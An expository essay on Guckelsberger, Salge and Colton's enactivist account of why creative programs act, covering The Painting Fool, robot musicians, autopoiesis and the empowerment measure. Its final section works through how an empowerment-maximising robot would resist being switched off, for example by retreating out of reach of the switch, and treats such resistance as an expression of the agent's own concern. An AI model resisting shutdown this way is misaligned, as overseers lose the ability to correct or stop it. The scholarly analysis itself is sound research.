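# Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton's Minimal Model of Intentional Creative Agency

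## The question of why a program creates, and the answers available in 2017

Christian Guckelsberger, Christoph Salge and Simon Colton, in *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity* (2017), asked why a creative program does what it does, and doubted that any program at the time could answer without citing its designer's goals. They proposed that a system has goals of its own only if it must keep acting to continue existing. They held that such a system is already creative in a minimal sense that does not use humans as the standard.

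Guckelsberger had degrees in art history and computer science and wrote his doctorate under Colton, according to Aalto University's *Teaching creativity to computers*. Salge worked in an adaptive systems group at the University of Hertfordshire and a games laboratory at New York University. Colton had spent some sixteen years on The Painting Fool, a program that he hopes people will one day take seriously as an artist. It is also the paper's main example of a program that cannot account for itself.

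Their field is computational creativity, which builds and studies software and robots whose behaviour people would call creative. The Association for Computational Creativity (2017) has run a conference since 2010 and received 69 submissions in 2017, the year of the paper. Cook and Colton (2015), in *Generating Code For Expressing Simple Preferences*, paraphrase a common definition of the field's aim as building systems whose behaviour "unbiased observers would deem to be creative". On that definition, whether a system is creative depends partly on what observers think. If observers change their minds once they learn why a program acted, the field has a problem by its own definition.

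Most definitions of creativity ask for novelty and value. A product is novel if it departs from what came before, and valuable if it is useful, apt or good of its kind. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) explain in *On the Creativity of AI Agents* that AI researchers like these criteria because both can be checked from the output alone. But the output alone doesn't show why it was made, since a writer with something to say and a program that picks lines at random could produce identical poems.

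Guckelsberger and his co-authors were looking for intentional agency, by which they mean the capacity to have a purpose or goal for one's actions. Many philosophers of creativity use the phrase more strictly and require the agent to represent the goal consciously. Nearly every creative program has something like a goal in its value function, a rule for rating actions, states or finished products as better or worse. A slogan-writing program might score each candidate for length and rhyme and keep the one with the highest score. Guckelsberger and his co-authors object to where such rules come from. A system has goal ownership if its goals arise from its own concerns and not from its designer's, so a scoring rule written by a programmer seems unlikely to qualify. Intrinsic motivation looks more promising. Psychologists use that term for doing something for its inherent satisfaction, and AI researchers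 use it for a drive that an agent computes from its own sensing and acting, without an external task reward.

### An interrogation with honest answers

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton open the paper with a thought experiment in which members of the public, researchers, and practitioners and critics of the relevant art question a state-of-the-art creative system about its work. The system may be a piece of software or a group of robots. It must always tell the truth, and it has unlimited conversational ability, so no failure can result from an inability to express itself.

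Unlike the Turing test, this requires the program to be truthful. In Alan Turing's 1950 game, a machine does well if a judge, conversing by text, cannot tell it from a person, so it may make up facts about itself, such as a childhood. A program that claimed to paint in blue out of grief might impress Turing's judge, but under the 2017 rules it would have to report that a sentiment score had dropped below a threshold.

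Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton expect that most participants would look only at the behaviour and the products, find them novel and valuable, and call the system creative. A few would keep asking why the system acted, and would not call it creative if they got no satisfactory answer. Nobody ran this experiment. The prediction draws on an earlier study by Anna Jordanous and Bill Keller, who found that intentionality is among the factors in how people perceive creative systems. Guckelsberger and his colleagues also make the stronger claim that the persistent questioners would have a valid reason for their verdict. Surveys of what people think cannot settle that claim.

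Guckelsberger and colleagues cite a precedent in Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, "has no pretensions to originate anything" and can do whatever people know how to order it to do. Readers usually take this as a remark about ability, but they interpret "pretensions" as motivations, so that a system needs its own motives to count as creative in its own right. This is a stretch as a reading of Lovelace, since "pretension" ordinarily meant a claim in the English of the time, and her next sentence is about what the engine can do. It does clarify their own view that a program could surprise its programmer every day and still act on someone else's motives.

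### The Painting Fool under questioning

The best case for The Painting Fool is a week in July 2013, when it made portraits of visitors to a Paris gallery. *You Can't Know my Mind* (Colton and Ventura, 2014) describes how it worked. Between sitters, the program ran sentiment analysis on articles from The Guardian, and the average over ten recent articles set one of six "moods". The mood determined the kind of adjective it aimed for, such as "colorful" when positive or "bleary" when negative. The program then picked an image filter, out of 1,000, that was likely to give a face that quality, and applied it to a picture of the sitter. The result was its "conception" of the portrait, which it rendered in simulated paint, pencil or pastel. Both the conception and the finished picture were scored by neural networks that had learned which visual features go with which adjectives. If the finished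 picture scored much worse than the conception, the program logged a failure and would later try that adjective in a different style.

When the program was in a very negative mood, it made no portrait, and the sitter left with a gloomy quotation from the news. Its makers recall in the computing magazine cs4fn that this happened several times when they badly wanted a portrait for some VIP. The program had an aim for each picture, checked the result against it, and could frustrate the people who wrote it. Colton and Ventura asked dozens of visitors for a good reason to call the program uncreative and report hearing no salient one. But they ran no experiment, and their posters had explained the software to those visitors in terms of moods and intentions.

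Guckelsberger and colleagues imagine this program with the truthful dialogue system attached. A sitter asks why it painted the portrait that way, and it answers that it had been reading a newspaper article, which it used to simulate a mood, and that the mood drove its artistic choices. When the sitter keeps asking why, the program answers that its programmer told it to read the newspaper, that the programmer wanted it to have an interesting backstory for its creative acts, and that the backstory is meant to make it appear more creative.

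The sitter wanted to know whether the program was creative and has learned that it behaves as it does in order to seem creative. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton call this a circularity, but the problem starts earlier. The program's answer about the mood refers to its own workings. Its answer about the newspaper refers instead to an instruction, and every question after that is really about Colton.

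Repeatedly asking why poses a problem for human painters too, because their answers will eventually lead to a teacher, a market or a wish for admiration. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton grant that human values come partly from other people's influence, but they reply that the goals of a program of this type come exclusively from other people. The programmer wrote the scoring rules, and even the mood depends on whoever wrote the article.

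Colton's view has changed little since. In *Twenty-Five Years of The Painting Fool Project*, Colton and Pérez Ferrer (2026) credit the Paris exhibit and similar projects with reducing complaints about autonomy in how the program works, which left the harder complaints about its motivation. They still think it reasonable to say that creativity in such systems originates more with the programmer.

Cook and Colton had tried to supply an answer one level further down. A program that must choose among equally good metaphors or colours usually picks at random or follows a rule that its designer liked, and they thought that both habits lowered the public's opinion of it. Their alternative was to evolve "preference functions", short pieces of code that take two items and return −1, 0 or 1, to rank one above the other or declare a tie. The search favoured functions that scored well on this formula:

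fitness = 0.5 × reflexivity + 0.25 × specificity + 0.25 × consistency

Reflexivity is the share of pairs for which swapping the two items reverses the verdict, so code that always favours the first item scores poorly. Specificity is the share of pairs that get a definite verdict. Consistency is the share of triples without a contradiction, such as ranking *a* above *b*, *b* above *c*, and *c* above *a*. The formula is not specific to any subject matter. For whole numbers, a population of 20 pieces of code reached high scores within 15 generations. A search on colours produced a function that ranks colours with more red higher.

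With such a function, The Painting Fool could truthfully say that it chose a reddish tone because it ranks redder colours higher. Nobody wrote that preference in, it stays the same from one portrait to the next, and a sceptic can test it with new examples, unlike a coin toss. But the explanation for why the program has this preference and not another, or why its preferences should be consistent, lies with its designers. Cook and Colton acknowledged that they built the generator, defined the metrics and supplied the fitness function. They also accepted that the preferences are in some ways equivalent to random choice, and claimed a benefit only for how people perceive the software.

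### A robot that accompanies and robots that get bored

Some researchers hoped that giving a program a body would help explain why it creates. In embodied AI, which owes much to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, behaviour arises from the loop between what an agent does and what it senses next. Such an agent's value function guides its behaviour by rating its actions, whereas a program like The Painting Fool uses a value function mainly to grade its products.

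Shimon is a robot that plays the marimba alongside a human pianist. Hoffman and Weinberg, in *Gesture-based Human-Robot Jazz Improvisation* (2010), built its playing out of movements instead of notes. In one part of the performance, the arms move in a cycle in time with the pianist's bass line, and a mallet strikes only if it is over a note of the current chord. The notes are a side effect of the robot's movement, and Hoffman and Weinberg write that only a machine could have conceived the result. In another part, each arm has a probability of striking at each point in the bar, and the pianist's recent rhythms raise or lower those probabilities.

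Guckelsberger and colleagues object that Shimon's designers hard-coded its goals and that the system fails once the pianist leaves the agreed protocol. The published design partly supports them. Shimon follows changes of tempo, but it identifies each chord by finding the best match among those in the current piece, and in one section it answers a phrase with a pre-set chord sequence. This brittleness seems to distract from the main point, though, because a Shimon that could follow any pianist would be a better accompanist, but its goal of accompanying would still come from Hoffman and Weinberg.

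*Evaluating Human-Robot Interaction with Embodied Creative Systems* (Saunders, Chee and Gemeinboeck, 2013) describes the second version of Curious Whispers, a small group of mobile robots that make music without accompanying anyone. Each robot has microphones, speakers and a movable plastic hood. It composes simple songs, rates songs for novelty and value, and performs those that rate as interesting. If another robot's song rates well, it composes a variation, closing its hood to rehearse. Six people tried to join in with a three-button synthesiser. They could get a robot to take up a tune, but the robots also kept trading songs without them.

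According to Guckelsberger and colleagues, interest in the original version follows a Wundt curve, a hump-shaped function that peaks at moderate novelty. A robot compares each tune with those it has heard before and gives a low score to any that is too similar or too different. When no tune from the other robots scores well enough, the robot makes its own. This is intrinsic motivation as AI researchers use the term, and it is the best of the answers available in 2017. Because nobody tells the robot which song to favour and its ratings depend on what it has heard, it could answer the first "why" about a song without mentioning its designers.

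### Borrowed goals and ungrounded symbols

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton raise two easily confused objections to these systems. The first is that the goals came from a designer. The second is that programs like The Painting Fool only manipulate symbols, and symbol manipulation cannot ground meaning, so such a program cannot have goals that mean anything to it.

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton rely on the philosopher John Searle and the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad for the complaint about symbols. Searle's Chinese Room argument of 1980 imagines a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. The person uses it to match incoming characters to outgoing ones so well that people outside think a Chinese speaker is replying, yet the person understands none of the conversation. Searle concluded that syntax, the rules for arranging symbols, is not sufficient for semantics,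 their meaning. In 1990 Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem, the question of what connects a symbol to the thing it stands for if the system can explain it only with other symbols.

The argument depends on the complaint about designers. Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton accept that an embodied agent can do without internal symbols, but they still reject Shimon and Curious Whispers. Similarly, even if The Painting Fool fully understood the word "bleary", the adjective would still come from a list that Colton and Ventura gave it.

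This helps the paper's argument, because researchers now dispute the complaint about symbols. The Painting Fool of 2013 already relied on neural networks, and language models are even further from the hand-written rules that the grounding problem originally concerned. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) restates the problem for systems that compute with vectors, or lists of numbers, and examines how those vectors could be about anything in the world.

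Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, found evidence that a form of grounding can emerge without anyone training for it. They trained models from scratch on transcripts of speech with children and gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for scene descriptions and one for speech. The models predicted "book" in speech more readily when the scene contained a book than when it contained something else, such as a toy, and simple co-occurrence did not fully explain the difference. A sceptic may object that the scene descriptions are themselves only tokens, but Wu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they used images. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) takes the opposing view, that language models avoid the grounding problem by using text whose human authors had already grounded the words, but on either view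 The Painting Fool's goals would still be Colton's.

The objection that a program's goals come from its designer would also apply to people, who did not choose to feel hunger or curiosity. Yet few would conclude that their hunger belongs to someone else. An outside origin therefore cannot be enough to disqualify a goal, and Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton need another criterion to distinguish a program's own goals from borrowed ones.

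Computing the goal inside the agent does not supply that mark. In *Accomplice*, Saunders and Gemeinboeck describe robots that sit behind a gallery wall, punch holes in it, and learn to capture images that differ from what they have seen or expect to see. They write that the robots "are programmed to be curious and, as such, are intrinsically motivated". This is correct by the usual definition, since the reward depends on the robot's own camera and memory, but a person decided to reward novelty. If Saunders had given the singing robots a curve that peaked at zero novelty, they would have been just as intrinsically motivated, but they would have sought out the most familiar tune in the room.

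Guckelsberger and colleagues ask why an agent should seek new stimuli instead of hiding in a dark room. Curiosity seems natural to people because people are curious, but a robot has a different body and situation, and the researchers see no justification for assuming that it shares human goals. They wanted a criterion for when a value function reflects the agent's own goals, and they looked for it in enactivism, a theory of the mind that starts from how living things keep themselves alive.

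## The 2017 model, in which goals come from self-maintenance

Enactivists think that living beings bring forth a meaningful world through their own activity, rather than copying a world that already has its meanings. One branch of enactivism, which owes much to the philosopher Alva Noë, is mostly about how action shapes perception. Guckelsberger and colleagues needed an account of purpose, so they turned to the autopoietic branch, which ties mind to how living beings maintain themselves. They draw mostly on *Enactive artificial intelligence* (2009), in which Froese and Ziemke investigated what robots with bodies and senses still lacked compared with animals.

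### A tree, a bacterium and a torpedo

Immanuel Kant called a living thing a "natural purpose" because it is both cause and effect of itself. His example was a tree, which produces other trees, keeps producing itself through metabolism, and has parts that depend on one another to survive. A watch also has parts that exist for the sake of the whole, but none of them makes the others. Froese and Ziemke conclude that an organism's purpose lies within itself, while a watch's lies with the people who make and use it. Kant, more cautiously, treated purpose in nature as an idea that observers need to make sense of organisms, and he doubted that natural science could explain it. *With Kant, Beyond Kant* describes how a more recent school of theorists departs from him by putting self-organisation ahead of design.

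The biologist Jakob von Uexküll extended the idea from the organism to its surroundings. He used the word *Umwelt* for the world as it matters to a particular animal, given what that animal needs to maintain itself. Villalobos and Ward (2015), in *Living Systems*, quote an example from the philosopher Evan Thompson, in which bacteria tumble until they happen to face a higher concentration of sugar and then swim toward it. The sugar exists independently of the bacteria, but it is food only in relation to a metabolism that can use it.

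Feedback steers a target-seeking torpedo much as it steers an animal towards food. For the philosopher Hans Jonas, the difference is that the torpedo exists whether or not it is running, while an organism that stops its metabolism is no longer an organism. Living things are therefore precarious, meaning that they cease to exist unless they keep acting, and Jonas thought that this gives them something to be concerned about.

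Guckelsberger and colleagues conclude from this contrast that a value function reflects a system's own goals only if it reflects a concern with keeping that system in existence. Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that the link between precariousness and a meaningful perspective is not strictly logically necessary. They ask readers to judge the link by how coherent a theory it makes possible.

### Closure and the viability boundary

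In the 1970s, the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela defined self-production more exactly and called it autopoiesis. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces components, which regenerate the network and make the system a distinct unity. In a cell, the metabolism builds the membrane, which keeps the metabolism's chemicals from drifting apart. Maturana and Varela thought autopoiesis was necessary and sufficient for life, but later researchers have argued that it is only necessary, as Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer (2022) recount in *Laying down a forking path*.

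Autopoiesis in this sense is strictly biochemical, which would exclude ordinary robots. Varela objected when people applied the word to social institutions, and he introduced the term "organisational closure" for the general case. A system has organisational closure if it is a network of processes that produce and sustain one another and so keep the system a distinct unity, whatever the processes are made of. Nervous systems and immune systems are supposed to qualify.

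Froese and Ziemke turned these ideas into two conditions for an artificial agent. The first, constitutive autonomy, requires the system to generate and maintain its own identity "at some level of description". They added that phrase because the same system can look autonomous at one level and not at another, so whoever describes it has some discretion. The second, adaptivity, requires the system to actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings to stay within the limits of its viability.

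Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton need adaptivity because closure is all or nothing. A system either maintains its organisation or it doesn't, so every event that fails to destroy it is equally good. An event that destroys the system has no significance for it either, because the system no longer exists. Judged by closure alone, a cell slightly short of food is no worse off than one with plenty.

*Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (Di Paolo, 2005) adds the degrees that closure alone lacks. A living system can change a good deal before it falls apart, and the viability boundary is the limit of that change. Let *d* be the distance between the system's present state and the boundary. Closure alone gives only the distinction between *d* > 0, where the system exists, and *d* = 0, where it stops existing. An adaptive system also distinguishes a falling *d* from a rising one. When *d* gets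 small enough, the system slows the fall or turns it into a rise, so that it does not reach the boundary while still moving outwards. According to Froese and Ziemke, the system needs no independent view of the outside world to do this, because it can gauge a threat by the effort needed to compensate for it.

Adaptivity would not be enough by itself. Froese and Ziemke discuss a hypothetical robot, taken from Paul Bourgine and John Stewart, that must keep moving around on a table without falling off. An experimenter could add a rule that it must stay on the left half. The robot might regulate its movements perfectly by that rule, yet crossing the middle would make no difference to the robot itself. Guckelsberger and colleagues make a similar complaint about the singing robots of Curious Whispers, because it is unclear how a preference for moderately novel tunes relates to a robot's continued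 existence.

### Two kinds of creativity in one cell

Guckelsberger and colleagues base the value of a change on its usefulness to the system that makes it, regardless of how beautiful or interesting it is. When a cell first forms out of a soup of molecules, no system exists yet that the change could be useful to. Once the cell has separated itself from its surroundings, every change to its structure either preserves or destroys it.

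If such a cell lived in a fluid where nothing threatened it, it would still have to keep replacing the molecules of its membrane. This is autopoietic creativity, a system's active change of its own structure to continue existing, whether or not the change is new in any interesting sense. The possible changes would depend only on the cell's present structure and internal dynamics, so they would be few, and an observer could list them in advance. Guckelsberger and colleagues accept that this need not be creative in the popular sense, and that the case is fictional because disturbances and shortages affect every physical system.

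Suppose a poison that the cell has encountered before seeps in. If the cell pumps it out as it did last time, its response is adaptive but not new. If it instead stiffens its membrane for the first time, it shows adaptive creativity, which means responding to disturbances in new ways that preserve the system. Suppose a second poison then seeps in that the cell has never encountered and cannot pump out. The cell also shows adaptive creativity if it survives by altering its metabolism to break this poison down.

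The definition is looser than this example suggests, because Guckelsberger and colleagues count any response to an unfamiliar disturbance as novel, as well as new responses to familiar ones. If the old pump had also worked on the second poison, the cell would have counted as creative for doing what it had always done. It seems better to require that the response itself be new.

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton call their model minimal because it concerns creativity "at the edge of being", where only the system's continued existence is at stake. The novelty is what the philosopher Margaret Boden calls P-creative, meaning new to the individual but not necessarily new in history. They call the model non-anthropocentric because it measures value from the agent's standpoint, so breaking down a poison can be a creative success even if every human observer finds it dull.

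### The argument step by step

1. A system has goals of its own only if its value function reflects a concern with its own continued existence.
2. Only a system with constitutive autonomy and a precarious existence can have that concern.
3. To last in an uncertain environment, such a system must also be adaptive.
4. The environment keeps producing disturbances that the system has not met, and no embodied system can have a ready-made response to all of them.
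5. An adaptive system must therefore be able to respond in ways that are new for it.
6. Those responses are valuable to the system because they preserve it.
7. Novelty and value are what people usually look for in creativity, so any agent with goals of its own must be adaptively creative.

The first three steps state necessary conditions. Froese and Ziemke explicitly do not claim that constitutive autonomy and adaptivity are sufficient for intentional agency, and they expect more conditions to be added. Guckelsberger and colleagues are similarly cautious, so their conclusion is narrower than the phrase "intentional creative agency" in their title suggests. If the argument works, every intentional agent is adaptively creative. But a bacterium could meet both conditions, and be adaptively creative, without meeting the other requirements for intentional agency. Guckelsberger and colleagues can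 say, as they do, that creativity occurs throughout the living world, but they would need a further argument to call the bacterium an intentional agent.

Di Paolo's definition of adaptivity requires a system to regulate itself only "in some circumstances", so an adaptive system may spend its whole life close to the viability boundary. Guckelsberger and colleagues hypothesized that a system that was creative all the time could move well away from it. They suspected that this would both require and produce more complex creativity, as the system altered its body, reshaped its environment or joined forces with others. They had no experiment to support this, but thought it would be promising to study agents driven by empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions could affect what it later senses.

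### Whether survival requires anything new

The words "in some circumstances" in Di Paolo's definition also create a problem for step 5. A cell in a pond where the same poison arrives every spring could satisfy the definition by pumping the poison out each time, without ever doing anything new. Adaptivity therefore does not entail creativity by definition, and the argument depends on step 4. Guckelsberger and colleagues defend that step by pointing out that extra internal machinery uses energy and material, so a system with a built-in response to everything would undermine its own viability.

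The claim that such agents "must necessarily" be creative is too strong. It is plausible if each threat needs its own response, but one simple response can cover many threats. A bacterium that tumbles whenever conditions get worse can use that same movement to escape chemicals that none of its ancestors ever met. A system needs a new response only when a disturbance defeats everything it can already do. That will probably happen eventually to anything that lives long enough in a changing world, but some systems will be lucky enough to avoid it, and others will die before they find a new response.

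A simple mechanism can produce new responses. Froese and Ziemke mention the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who explained adaptive behaviour through random change. In his account, a system whose vital variables leave their safe range keeps changing its own settings at random until the variables return to it. This would fit the definition of adaptive creativity, at least in a system that also maintained its own identity. The example is awkward because Cook and Colton object to random choice in creative programs. However, Ashby's system keeps a random change only if it restores stability, whereas a program that picks a colour at random is not affected by which colour it picks.

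### Whether "to go on existing" is an answer

If the cell had the same truthful dialogue system as The Painting Fool, it could be asked why it broke down the poison. It would answer that the poison was damaging its membrane. Asked why that matters, it would answer that without a membrane it would cease to exist. A questioner could then ask why it wants to go on existing. Jonas would answer that, for an organism, existing is the activity of maintaining itself, so there was never an inactive cell that needed a reason to start.

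The questioner can still ask for causes, and one answer could be that natural selection favoured cells of this sort. But natural selection is not a person whose purposes the cell serves, so answers about the cell don't lead to what someone wanted, unlike answers about The Painting Fool, which lead to what Colton wanted.

An artificial agent of this kind could still truthfully cite its maker as the source of its goal, but an outside origin does not disqualify a goal any more than it disqualifies human hunger. If the machine would cease to exist by failing at its goal, the goal matters to the machine as well as to its maker, whereas the earlier robot's goal of staying on one half of the table mattered only to its maker.

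Paintings are harder to explain by self-maintenance. "To go on existing" explains why the cell did this and not something else, but a painter could give the same answer for a blue canvas, a red canvas or a job in a bank, and some painters have ruined their health for their work. People usually want to know the reasons in the middle of the chain, such as a commission, a rivalry or a fondness for blue. The 2017 model accounts for almost none of these. By the standard it applies to Curious Whispers, it is also unclear how a human musician's taste for moderately novel tunes relates to the musician's viability.

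Guckelsberger and colleagues acknowledge an "explanatory gap" between their minimal agents and humans, and they expect social interaction to help close it. Virenque and Mossio (2023), in *What is Agency?*, still list the transition from agency to cognition among the challenges for theories of this kind. Enactivists can approach this transition through the view of Di Paolo and colleagues that agents take on new sources of norms as they develop. On this view, a painter might be maintaining an identity as a painter as well as a living body. This explains the painting better but weakens the original test, because people who give up painting continue to exist.

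### The candle flame

All of this assumes that self-maintenance can give a system purposes. Villalobos and Ward argue that enactivists have not shown this. They side with Maturana, who helped invent the concept of autopoiesis but did not think organisms have goals.

Their argument starts from the difference between an arrow, which has a beginning, an end and a direction, and a circle, which has none of these. What an organism senses affects how it moves, which in turn affects what it senses next, in a loop that runs through the environment. Nothing in the loop itself makes food its target any more than any other point along it, though an observer may describe the loop as aimed at food.

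Enactivists can reply that an organism interacts with some features of its surroundings and not others, as the bacterium does with sugar. Villalobos and Ward answer with the example of a candle. Its flame uses oxygen but not argon, and lasts only as long as the oxygen does, yet nobody thinks that the flame seeks or values oxygen. They ask why circular organisation and selective interaction should together be enough for purpose when neither is enough alone. The example is an especially serious problem for the 2017 model because a flame exists only while it burns, which makes it precarious in just the way that Jonas described.

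One reply is that the flame is circular in the wrong way. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, argue that a system determines itself only if it consists of constraints that depend on one another. A constraint is, roughly, a structure that channels a process, such as the membrane that a cell makes and that controls what enters it. A flame, by contrast, does not make its wick. However, Mossio and Bich concede that self-organising systems that last only while energy flows through them remain controversial, and a flame is plausibly one of these. García-Valdecasas (2021), in *On the naturalisation of teleology*, extends the objection to autocatalysis, in which a chemical reaction yields a product that speeds up the same reaction. He argues that autocatalysis has the defining features of autopoiesis without having any purpose.

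Adaptivity is a better reply, and Villalobos and Ward explicitly leave it out of their discussion. A flame that runs short of oxygen shrinks and goes out, whereas an adaptive system would register the decline and act to counter it. Requiring adaptivity therefore excludes the candle, and probably simple autocatalysis too. It is less clear that adding adaptivity is enough for purpose. A thermostat also registers a decline and counters it, though its own existence is not at stake, and a sceptic can again ask why self-production and regulation should amount to purpose when they occur together. Enactivists may have to answer that this combination is what purpose is in its most basic form. That would be a proposal about how to use the word, which fits Froese and Ziemke's request that readers judge the theory by its coherence.

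Enactivists also appeal to lived experience. Von Uexküll reasoned that because people know from their own case what it is to act in a meaningful world, and perceive animals as doing the same, it is reasonable to credit animals with worlds of their own. In a later article, Villalobos and Ward called enactivism's debt to Jonas anthropomorphic. *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT*, a commentary on that article, replies that the charge is ambiguous and could apply equally to Villalobos and Ward's own position. Another commentary, *Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, replies that enactivists do try to justify their claims about purpose rigorously and scientifically.

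The dispute matters for the 2017 model because the model is meant to avoid taking humans as the standard. It does avoid this for value, since human taste has no bearing on whether a cell's response is good for the cell. But if the reason for attributing concern to a cell is that people know concern from their own experience, the model's concept of concern still depends on the human case. If enactivists gave up that reason and found no other, adaptive creativity would still describe what the cell does, since its responses would still be new and still preserve it, but there would be no more reason to attribute a purpose to the cell than to the candle.

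## Whether such an agent can be built, and whether it would accept being switched off

A year before their "why" paper with Colton, Guckelsberger and Salge argued in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* (2016) that a single measure, empowerment, could meet both of Froese and Ziemke's conditions for an artificial agent, constitutive autonomy and adaptivity. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv had introduced empowerment in 2005 as a drive that needs no task or external reward.

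### How to compute empowerment

Empowerment treats an agent's body as a communication channel. The agent sends a signal into the world by acting and receives it by sensing. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, the most information, in bits, that could get through:

*E*(*s*ₜ) = max over *p*(*a*ₜ) of *I*(*S*ₜ₊₁; *A*ₜ)

Here *s*ₜ is what the agent senses now, *A*ₜ is its action, and *S*ₜ₊₁ is what it senses next. The term *p*(*a*ₜ) stands for the probabilities with which it might choose among its actions. *I* is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the next sensation:

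*I*(*S*ₜ₊₁; *A*ₜ) = *H*(*S*ₜ₊₁) − *H*(*S*ₜ₊₁ | *A*ₜ)

*H* is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. The first term is large if the agent might sense many different things next. The second is the uncertainty that remains once the action is fixed, so subtracting it removes whatever is due to chance. The maximum is taken over all ways of assigning probabilities to the actions. The probabilities that give the maximum are used only to calculate the capacity, and the agent need not follow them when it acts.

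If every action has one certain outcome, the formula reduces to the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can tell apart. Suppose a robot on a tiled floor can move to any of the four neighbouring tiles or stay where it is. In the open, its five actions have five outcomes. In a corner, two moves run into a wall and have the same outcome as staying, leaving three outcomes. The same method works for sequences of actions.

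| Situation | Outcomes of one action | Empowerment | Outcomes of two actions | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| Switched off | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

An agent that maximises empowerment takes the action that leads to the highest-scoring state, so this robot would leave the corner. It would seek places where it could do many things, whether or not it did any of them. The score depends on perception as well as control. A robot that could not sense its position or anything else it changed would score zero, even if it could move furniture. A robot whose wheels turned at random regardless of the command would also score zero, because the command would not help to predict the result.

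### Why zero empowerment is supposed to mean death

Guckelsberger and Salge start from a system that is already precarious and needs energy and material to maintain itself. To get them, it must be able to act on its surroundings and observe the result. Without that ability, its internal processes break down and it cannot restore them without outside help. They therefore place the viability boundary at zero empowerment and offer this as an alternative definition of death. They think it works better than a variable like battery charge, since a robot that is switched off has no empowerment even if its battery is full.

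An agent that keeps its empowerment above zero also preserves its capacity to keep it there. Guckelsberger and Salge liken this loop to Maturana and Varela's account of autopoiesis, in which a system holds its own organisation constant, and they conclude that an agent that maintains its empowerment has organisational closure. Empowerment also makes the agent adaptive, because it varies by degree and the agent can respond to a fall by moving away from danger before its empowerment reaches zero.

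The step to closure is the weakest part of the case. Closure requires processes that produce and sustain one another, but a factory-made robot could keep its empowerment high for years without producing any of its own parts. A body can also maintain itself while the person controls nothing, as happens under general anaesthetic. Empowerment seems a reasonable proxy for the viability of a creature that lives by sensing and moving, but maximising it does not turn a machine into such a creature.

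Guckelsberger and Salge also say that sense-making, the enactivist term for evaluating the world in relation to one's own continued existence, does not strictly require adaptivity. They imagine an agent crossing a narrow bridge in high wind. The agent is either intact or destroyed, with no damage in between. It can still treat the edge as worse than the middle, because the wind is more likely to blow it off from there. A year later, Guckelsberger and colleagues made adaptivity a condition of intentional agency. The two positions are compatible if intentional agency requires more than sense-making. The bridge example is also weaker than it looks, because an agent that notices a drift towards the edge and steps back is doing roughly what Di Paolo meant by adaptivity. The example shows that an agent can do this without being physically robust.

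### Three agents and a scarce resource

The evidence that empowerment keeps agents alive comes from an earlier simulation in Guckelsberger and Polani's *Effects of Anticipation in Individually Motivated Behaviour on Survival and Control* (2014). Three agents shared a resource that held at most 12 units and regrew by zero, one or two units per time step. On its turn, an agent could consume two units or idle. If it idled or found too little to consume, it went from satisfied to in need, or from in need to dead. Each agent therefore had to consume at least every second round to survive.

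The agents received no reward for living or penalty for dying. Each chose the action with the higher expected empowerment, calculated over sequences of up to ten actions, which required predicting what the others would do. Guckelsberger and Polani had the agents initially assume either that the others were greedy and consumed every round, or that they were parsimonious and consumed about half the time.

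The agents often behaved sensibly. When there was enough for everyone, they consumed constantly if they looked more than one step ahead and expected their peers to be greedy. When the resource was slightly scarce and they expected their peers to be frugal, they consumed while it was plentiful and saved when it ran low. Those that looked further ahead began saving sooner.

Guckelsberger and Polani then ran 21,600 simulations of eight rounds each, across 27 levels of scarcity. Survival dropped sharply at the scarcity level where the resource could no longer support all three agents, however thrifty they were. What the agents assumed about each other made little difference to survival over the full eight rounds. After four rounds, however, agents under severe scarcity had survived much more often if they expected the others to be thrifty.

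Some agents also behaved in a way that Guckelsberger and Polani call suicidal. If an agent expected greedy peers and severe scarcity, every course of action could seem to lead to the same outcome. All its options then scored zero, and it had no basis for choosing to live another round rather than die immediately. Looking further ahead could make this worse, because options that differed in the short term scored the same if they all eventually led to a dead end. An animal will eat today even if it is going to starve next week, but an empowerment maximiser that can foresee the starvation may have no reason to eat. The drive protects the agent's options, so it protects the agent's life only as long as staying alive keeps options open.

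In their 2016 paper, Guckelsberger and Salge cite Guckelsberger and Polani's simulation as showing that such agents can maintain a precarious existence. They add that a designer need not define a death state, which is only partly true of the simulation. Guckelsberger and Polani did define a state called "dead" that no action leads out of, but they did not have to program the agents to avoid it.

### The off switch

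A deactivated robot can do nothing to regain control, so its empowerment is zero. Guckelsberger and Salge infer from this that a robot that maintains its empowerment "would try to hinder an external force from shutting it down", but they did not test this on a robot.

Whether the robot on the tiled floor resists being switched off depends on its alternatives. Suppose someone is about to press its off switch, and the only place out of reach is the corner. The robot will have 0 bits if it stays in the open and 1.58 if it retreats, so it retreats, although nobody programmed it to avoid the switch. If it puts the chance of a shutdown at 50 percent, staying is worth 0.5 × 2.32, or 1.16 bits, and it still retreats. At 20 percent, staying is worth 1.86 bits, so it stays.

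The result could also change if the robot looked many steps ahead and predicted that someone would soon restart it. Its actions after the restart would then count, so being off would score above zero. The robot might therefore accept a shutdown for repairs, though this would give it no reason to accept a permanent one.

Guckelsberger and Salge acknowledge that most existing robots lose little by being off, because they do not depend on constantly repairing themselves. An ordinary robot that maximised empowerment over the next few seconds would resist being turned off for the night, even though it would be intact in the morning. Resisting would keep its empowerment high but would not be necessary for its survival. For a machine that had to keep rebuilding itself, a long shutdown would be fatal, and resisting it would express the concern that is supposed to make the machine's goals its own.

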